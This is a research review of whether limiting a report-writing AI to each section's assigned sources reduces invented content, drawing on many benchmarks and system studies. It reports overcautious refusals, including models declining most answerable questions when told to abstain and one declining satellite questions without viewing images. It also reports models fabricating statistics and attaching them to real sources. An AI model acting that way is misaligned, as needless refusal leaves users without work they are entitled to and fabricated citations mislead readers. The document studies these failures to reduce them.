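In the random text, eight scattered decoys made almost every answer wrong, although they added almost nothing to the length. They did much less harm in real documents. Placing the decoys next to the answer removed the problem and even raised the scores above those without decoys, probably because a group of nearly sorted words is easy to notice. If sources behave the same way, a builder who keeps all of them in the context could reduce confusion by grouping those on the same subject. But a puzzle about word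 order is very different from writing a report, so this idea needs testing.

The number of items to search mattered as well as the number of tokens. When Jain and Velingker used shorter strings to fit 60,000 words instead of 26,000 into the same 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%. (Both figures come from runs with a larger reasoning allowance than those in the table.) A hundred short extracts might therefore be harder to use correctly than ten long articles of the same total length. But models failed this benchmark mainly because they used up their output token allowance before answering, so the low scores are not evidence of invention.

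### From a fabrication rate to a report

A fabrication rate of 7% applies only to questions about missing information, so it does not mean that 7% of the claims in a report will be invented. In RIKER, the model has to reply to every trap question, whereas a report writer can usually leave out a point that the sources don't cover. The writer faces similar pressure if the outline includes a paragraph on the cost of a dam and none of the sources gives the cost, but most paragraphs in a competent outline have some evidence behind them.

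The number of inventions therefore depends on how many facts are missing from the writer's sources and how often the writer invents them. Suppose the full collection lacks one fact that a section needs, and the section's assigned sources lack three. A writer given the full collection, and so a longer context, invents a missing fact 12% of the time, while a writer given only the assigned sources does so 8% of the time. The first would average 0.12 inventions per section and the second 0.24. In this hypothetical case, restriction lowers the fabrication rate by a third but doubles the number of inventions.

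Most of these tests also require only a short answer, whereas a report may run to thousands of words. Chroma tested long outputs by asking models to copy a list of up to 10,000 words in which every word was the same except for one variant. All the models copied less accurately as the list grew. From about 500 words, some of the Gemini models began to produce words that were not in the list. Copying a repeated word is an unusual task, but the results show that errors can increase with length even when a model needs no outside facts.

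Belem and colleagues likewise found that points later in a summary were less often correct. Some of these were closing remarks that added nothing, so the pattern does not prove that the models invented more as they went on. If the pattern holds for reports, restricting the sources would solve only part of the problem, and might make it worse if the restricted writer produces longer reports, as in WebWeaver.

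The largest uncertainty is about the leading commercial models, which Roig did not test. The open-weight models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and their fabrication rates differed so much, even within one family, that they are a poor guide to any other model. A builder could get a more relevant figure by generating new documents with the same method and testing the chosen model at the two lengths under consideration, such as 10,000 tokens for a section's own sources and 70,000 for the whole collection.

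## How much of the gain comes from the restriction itself

A system that writes each section from assigned evidence usually differs from a one-pass writer in other ways too. For example, WebWeaver's restricted writer cited more accurately than the writer with the whole evidence store, but it may also have reasoned more carefully before each section. At least four other changes could reduce unsupported claims even without the restriction.

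The section writer may be a stronger model than the one-pass writer. Its notes may also be cleaner, because a builder who assigns evidence to sections may store exact quotations instead of summaries of summaries. It produces less text at a time, which helps if models make more mistakes late in a long output. Many systems also check each section before accepting it, and the same check could remove unsupported claims from a one-pass report.

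*FS-Researcher* (2026) describes a system that makes several changes at once. Its developers found that reports written in one pass read like lists of facts, so their writer composes one section per session and must pass a checklist review before the section counts as complete. A final review of the whole report can reopen any section. If this writer makes fewer unsupported claims, the shorter units, the section checks or the final review could be responsible. Restriction probably isn't the cause, since the writer can use all the collected evidence for every section.

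### Tracing each error to its origin

Hirsch and colleagues offer a way to find where errors begin in such a system. Besides the orchestrator and MS-Agent's reporter, the three systems they studied include searchers, which condense web pages, and researchers, which write notes from the results.

The method tests one sentence of an agent's output against everything that agent received. A judging model, GPT-5 mini, copies all the passages that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the sentence counts as a hallucination. Otherwise, the method removes any passages without a citation and tests the sentence again, to see whether the agent relied on uncited material. Finally, it checks whether the sentence carries the citations of the passages it depends on. An agent that faithfully repeats an invented figure passes, because the figure was in its input.

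The method traces an error back from a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support. It first tests the agent that wrote the sentence. If that agent passes, it tests the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and continues back until an agent fails or it reaches a web page. In one AI-Q run, the search tool's summary included a claim, found in none of the retrieved pages, that a new US Space Force office would share tracking data through joint databases. The researcher repeated the claim with links to real articles, and the orchestrator repeated the claim and the links. Giving the orchestrator fewer notes would not have prevented the error if this note was still among them.

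To validate the method, two graduate students independently labelled the same 50 AI-Q sentences, and a third settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.71 between the two students and 0.62 between the method and the final labels. The method chose the same supporting passages as the students for 75% of the relevant sentences. Individual traces are therefore uncertain, especially those that go through several agents. The validation did not cover the other two systems.

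Hirsch and colleagues ran the systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench and checked up to ten sentences per agent for each task. The table shows the percentage of sentences with any kind of mistake, including citation mistakes.

| Agent | Model | Task | Sentences with a mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Agent searcher | GPT-5 nano | Summarize one page | 0.9 |
| TrajectoryKit searcher | gpt-oss-20b | Summarize one page | 14.9 |
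| AI-Q searcher | Tavily search service | Summarize all results of a query | 62.0 |
| MS-Agent researcher | GPT-5 mini | Write notes | 46.6 |
| TrajectoryKit researcher | gpt-oss-20b | Write notes | 50.0 |
| AI-Q researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | Write notes | 70.8 |
| MS-Agent reporter | GPT-5 mini | Write one chapter at a time | 61.6 |
| MS-Agent orchestrator | GPT-5 | Edit the report | 16.8 |
| AI-Q orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | Write the report | 30.9 |
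| TrajectoryKit orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | Write the report | 92.5 |

The agents that summarized a single page did far better than the one that summarized all the results of a query. Extracts copied from single pages were also reliable, with faults in 3.8% of AI-Q's and 6.4% of MS-Agent's.

A stronger model can't explain these low rates. GPT-5 nano was the smallest model in MS-Agent and made the fewest mistakes. TrajectoryKit used the same model throughout, and its error rate rose from 14.9% when it summarized one page to 50.0% when it wrote notes and 92.5% when it wrote the report. These results are some of the best evidence in the study that working from less material helps. But condensing a page is also easier than planning and writing a report.

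The 62.0% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from an answer that Tavily, a commercial search service, generates for each query, using a different model and instructions from the other searchers. The answer also covers only the top three results. If going from one document to three caused that many errors, a section with ten assigned sources would also be prone to errors. Taken at face value, the result supports extracting evidence from one page at a time more than it supports giving a writer ten sources instead of a hundred.

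MS-Agent's reporter shows that writing in smaller units does not guarantee accuracy. Hallucinations made up 78% of its mistakes, which means that about 48% of its sampled sentences contained something its input did not fully support. The equivalent figure for AI-Q's orchestrator, which writes the whole report, is about 10%. The reporter used GPT-5 mini and the orchestrator used the stronger GPT-5.2. Hirsch and colleagues consider this a plausible reason for the difference, but note that they did not test it by swapping the models. They also don't describe a separate set of notes for each chapter, so the reporter may not have been restricted to assigned evidence.

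Hallucinations nevertheless made up only about 11% of the errors in MS-Agent's final reports. This may be partly because tracing stops at the first fault. For example, the orchestrator sometimes left in citations to the system's internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. The method would attribute the error in such a sentence to the orchestrator without checking whether the reporter had invented the sentence's content.

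TrajectoryKit's reports had a citation recall of 7.1%, compared with 58.7% for AI-Q and 28.5% for MS-Agent. Nearly all of its errors were hallucinations, often a precise but invented statistic attributed to a real source. Its reports still scored about as high for quality as MS-Agent's.

### Cleaner notes and a one-sentence instruction

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q, one at a time, on all 50 English tasks in DeepResearch Bench. The orchestrator normally receives each researcher's note, followed by extracts from the pages the note cites. In one version, they deleted the notes and kept only the extracts. In the other, they kept the notes but told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. The table gives the mean scores with their standard errors.

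| Version of AI-Q | Report quality | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.6 ± 0.4 | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 |
| Extracts only | 52.4 ± 0.7 | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 |
| Added instruction | 52.6 ± 0.6 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 |

Using only extracts raised recall by 5.2 points and precision by 6.5, with almost no change in report quality. If the scores for the two versions were independent, the standard errors of these differences would be about 5.7 and 3.6 points. The gain in recall could then easily be due to chance, while the gain in precision is more convincing. All versions were tested on the same 50 tasks, so comparing them task by task could give a firmer answer.

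The orchestrator still had the extracts from every cited page in its context, so this was not restricted writing. It lost only the notes, which duplicated some of the evidence and contained many mistakes. Cleaner notes alone may therefore improve precision by about as much as WebWeaver's restriction improved citation accuracy. They could explain why one research system cites better than another, but they don't explain WebWeaver's result, because both of its writers worked from the same store of extracts.

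Adding the instruction raised recall as much as deleting the notes did. After the change, the share of the orchestrator's errors that were sentences missing their citation fell from 48% to 13%. A builder who introduced restricted writing and rewrote the instructions at the same time could easily credit the restriction with this improvement.

### Writing in sections with and without a checker

*RH-RAG* (Singh, 2026) separates the effect of writing section by section from the effect of checking. The system is for organizations that can't send confidential documents to an outside provider, so it uses models of seven or eight billion parameters, which are small enough to run on local hardware.

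A planner writes an outline and a set of search terms for each section. For each section, the writer gets the five best-matching passages, a sentence or two about the previous section and a running summary of the document so far. After each section, a checker splits the text into individual claims and finds five passages for each one. An entailment model, which tests whether one text follows from another, checks whether the passages support the claim. If fewer than 80% of the claims pass, the system looks for more evidence and rewrites the failed sentences, up to three times.

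Singh compared this system with two that write everything in one pass. One uses standard retrieval, which finds matching passages directly, and the other uses hierarchical retrieval, which also draws on summaries of the document's sections. The test had 170 questions about novels, financial reports and US court cases. SummaC and AlignScore are automatic measures of how well a text agrees with its source, and higher scores are better.

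| Version | SummaC, novels | SummaC, finance | SummaC, law | AlignScore, novels | AlignScore, finance | AlignScore, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, standard retrieval | 40.9 | 41.4 | 40.2 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 71.2 |
| One pass, hierarchical retrieval | 46.3 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 71.3 | 73.1 | 72.6 |
| Sections, no checker | 41.7 | 42.8 | 41.4 | 73.3 | 74.2 | 73.7 |
| Sections with checker | 47.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 | 76.7 | 78.5 | 78.3 |

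Without the checker, writing in sections beat the standard one-pass system on both measures, but only by 0.4 to 2.5 points. Compared with hierarchical retrieval, it scored one to two points higher on AlignScore but lower on SummaC in all three domains, by as much as 4.6 points for novels. The lower SummaC scores contradict Singh's statement that every stage of the system improved both scores on the financial documents.

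The checker made a much larger difference, adding about six points to SummaC and three to five to AlignScore, so most of this system's improvement in support came from checking. Planning and writing in sections mattered more than the checker for the quality of the prose, as judged by GPT-4o.

The figures may overstate the checker's benefit, because the checker and SummaC both rely on entailment models, and a text rewritten until it passes one such model will probably score well on another. Singh also doesn't report how much the scores vary between runs. The one-pass systems used retrieved passages too, so the test compares ways of writing from selected evidence and doesn't include a writer with all the material in its context.

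Using a stronger model was about as effective as adding the full system to the small model. GPT-4o wrote from retrieved passages without Singh's planner or checker and scored 49.1 on SummaC and 79.1 on AlignScore for the novels, slightly above the small model with the full system. On the legal cases, GPT-4o scored higher on SummaC and slightly lower on AlignScore.

Checking can also improve a support score by removing useful material. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a four-billion-parameter model write research briefs and tried three repairs: dropping unsupported claims, rewriting them or changing their citations. The share of cited claims supported by their sources rose from 44% to 66–69%, but the share of relevant papers cited fell from 39% to 27–30%. Belem and colleagues had less success with five simple ways of filtering summaries, which reduced hallucinated content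 by at most seven percentage points and relevant information by up to six.

### Errors near the end of long outputs

A model that writes one section at a time might make fewer mistakes simply because each output is short. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, tested where errors occur in a summary. They had four models summarize documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, broke the summaries into individual facts and used an entailment model to score how well the document supported each fact. They divided each summary into five equal parts and compared the average scores.

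Three of the four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini) usually did worst near the end. In summaries of 100 to 200 words, this drop was about the same for documents of 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, so input length doesn't seem to cause it, at least in this range.

The drop was larger in long summaries, which ran to as many as 2,000 words for the longest documents. For 8,000-token documents, Llama's average score was 0.76 in the first fifth and 0.61 in the last. But the drop did not grow steadily with document length. The gap between the last fifth and the average of the rest was 3.3 points for 1,000-token documents, 11.8 for 3,000, 6.5 for 4,000 and 10.8 for 8,000.

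Yang and colleagues suggest that accuracy drops at the end of a summary because models attend more to their own earlier text as they write, and less to the source. They found this shift in most of the models but not in Mistral 7B, which also had no consistent drop at the end, though a correlation across four models is weak evidence for a cause. The drop could also occur because the end of any summary contains minor details that are harder to get right. But in a comparison on news articles, human summaries became less accurate in the middle and recovered at the end, while Llama's continued to decline.

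If the explanation is right, starting a new section would not reset the model if thousands of words of its own writing were still in its context. WebWeaver keeps the earlier sections in context, whereas Singh's system replaces them with a short summary. Yang and colleagues did not test whether this difference matters.

They tested ways to prevent the drop. One was to split a 7,000-token document into chunks, summarize each one and merge the results. Another kept the document whole but changed how the model chooses each token, so that it relies more on the context when the context conflicts with its parametric knowledge. The table shows Llama's support scores for each fifth of the summary.

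| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Chunks, then merge | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Greater reliance on context | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Working in chunks almost removed the drop and made no difference at the start, as one would expect if shorter outputs were responsible. But it also shortened the input for each step, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The other method left the drop in place but raised the earlier scores. Both methods average about 0.77 over the five parts, compared with 0.72 for the unmodified model. A builder could therefore get the same overall improvement without dividing the document.

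Models also become less accurate in longer texts when they have no sources. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that 94.5% of the facts in 100-word biographies were correct, compared with 90.5% in biographies of about 500 words. These figures measure whether the facts are true, not whether sources support them, but they show that accuracy can fall without a long input. According to Chaganti, the paper attributes the decline to models running out of facts they reliably know. A report writer could have a similar problem if it had to write a section longer than its sources could support, and dividing the report into sections would not help.

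Shorter outputs are not always better supported. When Belem and colleagues asked models for only the points that several documents shared, the models wrote shorter summaries but hallucinated more, by about ten percentage points for news and four for conversations. The difficulty of finding shared points seems to have outweighed any benefit from writing less.

### Choosing the evidence for each sentence

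A more extreme method assigns evidence separately to each sentence. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini copy the relevant passages from a set of documents, group them by planned sentence and then write the text. Each sentence cited the passages in its group. In the baseline, Gemini wrote and cited in one pass, citing whole documents.

Human annotators checked whether the citations fully supported each sentence. For answers to questions, choosing the passages first raised the share of supported sentences from 87.6% to 94.4%. For summaries of several documents, it lowered the share from 89.3% to 79.9%. Choosing the passages first also cut the average checking time from 59 to 35 seconds for answers and from 47 to 22 seconds for summaries.

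The poor result for summaries is partly due to the stricter test. The baseline cited about 844 tokens of source text per sentence, compared with 75 for the new method, so its citations were much more likely to include the necessary evidence. Annotators found partial support for about 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences, and the missing details were often next to the chosen passage.

The writer could use those details because Slobodkin and colleagues marked the chosen passages but kept each document in the context up to its last marked passage. The writer's sentences were therefore often faithful to the text in its context, even when their citations were too narrow. Deleting the unmarked text might have prevented these mismatches, but it would also have removed context the writer needed to understand the passages.

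For answers, an automatic judge rated the baseline at 49.8% and the new method at 89.3%, a gap of nearly 40 points, while the human annotators found a gap of seven. This is a good reason to be cautious about the other comparisons, in which models did all the grading.

*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) tests a later version of the idea with a better control. The system breaks news articles into short claims, each with an exact quotation, and merges claims that mean the same thing. It then selects the most important ones, and a model rewrites them as a summary, marking each sentence with the claims it uses. In the control, the same model rewrites the same claims without marking the sentences, and a separate step finds citations afterwards.

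Guan's comparison keeps the evidence constant and changes only when the citations are chosen. Choosing them before writing guarantees that every sentence can be traced to a source passage, but Guan found that it does not make the citations more accurate. It therefore makes a text easier to check, but is probably not why a system makes fewer unsupported claims. Because both versions used the same selected claims, the comparison does not measure how much the selection helped.

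### The same model with different evidence

*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of selection. Five open-weight models answered the same questions under four conditions: with no evidence, with the full text, with passages chosen by a search program, and with only the passages that human annotators had marked as necessary. Comparing the conditions shows how much of the evidence's benefit remains when the input is longer.

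Suppose a model scores 20 with no evidence, 80 with only the necessary passages and 65 with the full text. The necessary passages alone raise its score by 60 points and the full text raises it by 45, so with the full text the model gets 75% of the possible benefit. Subtracting the score without evidence removes the part that comes from what the model already knew.

On artificial tasks, the models recovered less of the evidence when it was part of a long text than when they had it alone. On more realistic questions that required several passages, they did better with the full text than with the passages the search program selected. Improving the search narrowed some of the gaps but did not reverse the result. A small context therefore helped when it contained exactly the right evidence, but hurt when an ordinary search had to choose its contents. The models were answering questions, so the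 experiment does not measure how often they would invent something in a report.

Chaganti instead had the model write briefs with citations, using the same small model throughout. Each of the 63 tasks took its question from the title and abstract of a real research paper. In one condition, the model wrote from papers found by a search. In the other, it wrote from papers that the research paper had cited, a nearly ideal assignment of sources. Chaganti also varied how much of each paper the model received. The table gives the percentage of cited claims that the cited paper supported.

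| Characters from each paper | Papers found by search | Papers the authors cited |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 44.6 | 36.7 |
| 800 | 55.4 | 51.3 |
| 1,200 | 57.2 | 52.4 |
| 1,500 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Claims were better supported in both conditions when the model received more text from each paper. The pattern was the same with a second judging model. Shortening the context by cutting every source to a few lines may therefore increase the number of unsupported claims. Part of the effect could come from which text the model received rather than how much, because the first few hundred characters were mostly the title and abstract.

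Better sources improved coverage but had little effect on support. With 1,500 characters per paper, the model did equally well on support with the search results and with the papers the authors had cited, although about a third of the search results it cited were not among those papers. The second judge rated support slightly higher with the author-cited papers, 65% to 61%. The model also cited 60% of the relevant papers when given the better sources, compared with 40% otherwise.

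These results come from one small model with a context window of about 8,000 tokens. More than half of the sentences in its briefs had no citation, so the support scores exclude them. Both conditions used short contexts. Removing the less relevant papers made little difference here, but it might matter more in a context of 70,000 tokens.

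## What happens when the assigned sources do not cover the section

Limiting a model to the sources assigned to a section can cause an error that it would avoid if it saw all the sources. The outline may ask the section to state a fact whose only source is assigned to another section. The model may then supply the fact from what it learned in training.

### A date assigned to another section

Suppose the outline for the report on the dam requires the resettlement section to include the date the reservoir filled. Only the engineers' completion report gives that date, March 1974, and the outline assigns that report to the construction section. The resettlement section has ten other sources, one of which mentions that workers finished the dam wall in 1972.

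The writer can omit the date or state that its sources don't give one. It can also write "1974" from parametric knowledge, which is true but unsupported. Or it can assume that the reservoir filled as soon as the wall was finished and write "1972", which is unsupported and false. It may also cite one of its ten sources for the date. A writer given the whole context would have had the completion report, but might have overlooked it.

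The planner made a mistake by assigning the report to only one section. A writer working on another section without the report makes a second mistake if it gives a date anyway. A more careful writer would leave the date out, but the planner would have to assign the report to that section for the writer to supply it.

A builder can tell these errors apart by searching the whole collection for the missing fact. If it is in the section's own sources, the writer overlooked or misread it. If it is only in another section's sources, the planner misassigned it. If it is not in the collection, either the research missed it or the outline required something that nobody has published, and a writer given the whole collection would lack it too. The tracing method of Hirsch and colleagues would not catch the planner's mistake because it compares each sentence with what its writer received, so it would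 attribute an invented date to the writer.

How often a planner's omission matters depends on how strictly the system limits the writer to assigned evidence. When the limit is strict, as in *ViDR*, the writer cannot make up for an omission. In *SearchOS-V1* (2026), the writer lists the evidence it cites for each section but can read everything the system has collected.

### Writing from short statements with nothing missing

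Models add unsupported material even when their sources cover the task. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) gave models an instruction and a list of short factual statements, and asked for a text that added nothing to those statements.

In six of the eight tasks, such as writing biographies and answering history questions, the model had to include every statement. The researchers had extracted the statements from an existing answer, so all of them were relevant. The lists averaged about 12 to 50 statements, depending on the task. In the other two tasks, summarizing news articles and answering questions about documents, the model could choose which statements to use.

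The study's best-known result, that even leading models hallucinated in over 70% of outputs, comes from the first six tasks, which also count omissions as hallucinations. A biography that left out one of fifty statements would count as hallucinated. The other two tasks penalize only additions, so they better indicate how often models make things up. The table gives the averages for those two tasks.

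| Model | Claims supported (%) | Outputs with an unsupported claim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 50.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.2 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 87.6 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned and preference-trained | 93.3 | 47.1 |

GPT-4o added something unsupported to 16% of the news summaries, which were supposed to be only 20 to 25 words long, and to 49% of the answers about documents. These models are now old, and the test is strict. It counts a claim as supported only if the claim means the same as one of the statements, so it could reject a valid inference from two statements. Even so, a short and relevant context did not stop these models from adding to it.

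The last two rows show the effect of training. The researchers first fine-tuned the small Llama model on examples whose text stayed close to the statements provided. They then deleted some statements at random from each list, had the model write from the rest, and trained it to prefer whichever text matched the list it was given. The deletions resemble gaps in the assigned evidence, and the model learns to write less when it has less evidence.

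On the six tasks that required the model to include every statement, training raised its combined score for omissions and additions from 69.1 to 91.0, about the same as GPT-4o's. On the other two tasks, the preference training made individual claims more reliable but slightly increased the share of outputs with at least one unsupported claim. Longer outputs may explain this increase, since the trained model had trouble keeping to the word limit for news summaries.

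One of the six tasks used statements that contradicted what the models had learned in training. It swapped the names in biographies, so that a model had to describe Oscar Wilde as the discoverer of quantum mechanics. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.0 on the ordinary biographies to 74.6, and the untrained small Llama's fell from 83.5 to 23.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 93.1 to 1.0 because it consistently refused to write the false biographies. A report whose sources correct a widespread error would create a milder form of this conflict, and restricting the context would not remove it.

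### Questions that the context cannot answer

A source can be on the right subject and still lack the necessary fact. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is relevant, but only a passage that names the laboratory, CERN, is sufficient.

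*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. Applying this label doesn't require knowing the right answer, so software can do it before a model writes anything, but a context that supports a wrong answer can also count as sufficient. Given instructions and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the same label as human annotators for 93% of 115 difficult question-context pairs.

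The table shows how models answered those 115 questions, divided by the human labels. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
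| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

With insufficient context, all four models declined to answer far more often, but they still answered 38% to 50% of the questions. Joren and colleagues count only the wrong answers as hallucinations, but in a sourced report the right answers would be unsupported too. Only 52 questions had insufficient context, so each accounts for about two percentage points.

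Related material may make a model more willing to guess. On one set of questions, Gemma gave wrong answers 10.2% of the time with no context and 66.1% of the time with insufficient context. Rashtchian and Juan suggest that added context increases the model's confidence. But the 66.1% covers only the questions whose context was insufficient, and these may have been harder.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test of commercial systems. In 89% of the cases where one product, CustomGPT.ai, refused to answer, its search had returned nothing to cite. Its wrong answers were rare, at 64 out of 3,000, but 98% of them cited sources. A section with no sources may therefore be safer than one with ten sources on the right subject that all lack a date the section needs.

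The accuracy of a model's guesses from parametric knowledge depends on the subject. In *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), models answered 97% to 100% of questions about Mexican regulations correctly when given the evidence, but only 16% to 36% without it. The models could decline to answer, so not all of the remaining responses were wrong answers.

### Stored knowledge and wrong citations

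In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong citations occur when a model's stored knowledge overrides its sources. They took measurements inside two small Llama models as the models wrote reports from up to 15 documents. In each layer of such a model, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then adjusts the result. Earlier research links the feed-forward network to facts learned in training, so Dassen and colleagues treat attention as reading and the feed-forward network as recall.

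Each time a model wrote a citation number, researchers measured how strongly the feed-forward networks changed its internal state and whether this change pointed in the same direction as the change from attention. They also measured how closely the citation matched the source text the model was attending to. A judging model labelled 31% of the smaller model's 301 citations as wrong, and 19% of the larger model's 572.

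In both models, recall of stored knowledge was stronger for correct citations than for wrong ones. Dassen and colleagues conclude that stored knowledge helps a model cite correctly when combined with reading. In their example, a model writes that the standard adult dose of a drug is 100 mg, but cites a document that gives 10 mg instead of the one that gives 100 mg. Recall of the 100 mg figure is strong, but the link to the source text is weak.

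They also argue that the two processes reinforce each other in the smaller model but contribute different information in the larger one. The evidence for this difference is thin, because it comes from only one of three versions of their detector for wrong citations. The other two showed reinforcement in both models, and one of them had almost the same accuracy as the version that showed the difference.

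These are correlations, and the experiment didn't test what the models would write if a source were removed. The results do suggest that suppressing a model's stored knowledge could make its citations worse. The detector is not yet reliable enough to repair a report. In the larger model, it caught 69% of the wrong citations, but two thirds of the citations it flagged were correct.

### Telling the writer to leave a gap

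Instructing the model to stay within its sources is the easiest remedy, and it can work very well. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked two models three-part questions about subjects such as immigration and university admissions. The reference material covered one, two or all three parts, just as a section's sources might cover only some of its outline. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence instructing the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover a part. The rates fell to 0% and 6%.

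The remaining errors were mostly overstatements. If the material stated that most programmes require a test score of 6.5, a model might answer that "the score needed is 6.5". With the instruction in place, the first judging model found such additions in 2% of Claude's answers to parts the material covered and 8% of Llama's. A stronger judge found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers. The test had only 30 cases, all written by Mohammadi, but it shows that a model can stop filling gaps in its sources and still exaggerate what they support.

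Telling a model to decline when its sources lack the answer is less useful when a source is misleading. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, found that small models followed this instruction when evidence was missing, but not when a passage contained a plausible wrong answer. The passage supports the wrong answer, so telling the model to keep to its sources is unlikely to help.

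Other instructions may conflict with the rule to use only the assigned sources. The section prompt in *Deep-Reporter* (2026) lists requirements and tells the writer it "must address all" of them. If the sources cover only four of five requirements, the writer can't comply without adding something the sources don't contain. A builder should therefore state which rule takes priority. The rules in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) do this by allowing the model, when evidence is missing, only to look through the candidate evidence again or to explain the gap and its effect on the report.

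The main drawback of telling models to decline when evidence is missing is that they may also decline when they have enough. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, the instruction made Llama withhold 7% of the answers it could have given, up from 1%, while Claude withheld none. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o did much worse, refusing over 60% of the answerable questions, though it missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals on single passages. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) reports that offering models the option to decline lowered their accuracy by 2.5 to 5.7 points on compact contexts. When no answer followed from the context, the models still gave one 25% to 43% of the time.

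The newest models can be overcautious too. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested them on questions about satellite images. On one type of answerable question, GPT-6 Astra replied that it had insufficient evidence in 38.8% of runs, mostly without viewing an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three runs, but Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. A model that declined this often when writing a report would leave gaps in sections that its sources covered adequately. But searching satellite images is very different from writing from text already in the context, so the rate may differ for report writing.

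A writer limited to one section's sources doesn't know what the other sections' sources contain. If the writer of the resettlement section states that no source records when the reservoir filled, the construction section may give the date two pages later. Leaving a marked placeholder is safer, because software or an editor can then look for the date in the rest of the collection. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system for drafting scientific papers, records unresolved placeholders for each section.

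Sometimes the writer can make a broader claim instead. *CLADE* (2026) deals with evidence that narrows an answer without settling it. If one of the resettlement sources describes boats on the full reservoir in 1976, the writer can say that the reservoir had filled by then. Leaving off the citation is a weaker solution. *Nomad* (2026) describes a system that leaves unsupported claims uncited instead of linking them to irrelevant sources. This keeps the citations accurate, but the unsupported claim stays in the report.

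### Supplying the missing evidence

Another remedy is to check each section's evidence before writing begins. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that completes this kind of check before it writes its final answer to a question. In the paper's example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so a checking model identifies the missing part and triggers a new search for terms such as "rashes".

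The product answered 90.1% of the FRAMES questions correctly, even when its search had to choose among four document collections. Google reports accuracy up to 34% higher than with standard retrieval. However, the product also plans its searches and rewrites the queries, so the gain doesn't come from the check alone. The test also measured correct answers, not how often the product made things up.

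Checking a section takes more work than checking a question, because the outline may ask for dozens of facts. Suppose it asks for 100 facts across the report and the assigned sources lack ten of them. A checker that is wrong 7% of the time, like the one Joren and colleagues tested, would catch about nine of the ten gaps and raise about six false alarms. Each alarm requires another search, and the missed gap leaves the writer without a source for that fact.

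Some research systems check for missing evidence as part of their planning. *VeriTrace* attaches a list of criteria to each concept and carries unmet ones over to later searches, although the search can end with some still unmet. The system in *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) keeps a map of facts and their relations separate from the outline. In a report comparing three investors, the map showed that the research had not connected one of them, Duan, with opportunity cost, so the system searched for that link. A system that used only the outline kept searching for Duan's philosophy in general and missed this connection.

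But the checker has to compare each section's requirements with the sources assigned to that section. Checking the whole collection would not reveal that the resettlement section's sources lack the date, because the date is elsewhere in the collection.

If the gap appears only during writing, the writer can request more evidence, but it must first detect the gap, just as it must before declining. Singh's system avoids this requirement by checking the finished claims and fetching new passages for those that fail. Both approaches take extra time and model calls, and every added source loosens the restriction.

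Requesting only the missing material should add less to the context than retrieving more sources for every section. *RCL* (2026) compared the two approaches on nine programming tasks, counting calls to functions that did not exist. In three tasks, the system detected that it had too little material and searched again, which cut the invented calls in those tasks from seven to three. Retrieving more material for every task left the total at ten, the same as the baseline. Nine tasks are too few to establish the size of the benefit, but the result favours requesting what is missing over adding material to every context.

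The simplest solution to the planner's mistake is to assign the completion report to both sections. *VeriTrace* allows such sharing. When a search for one concept also produces findings on another, the system links the search to both, so its evidence can be used to write about either.

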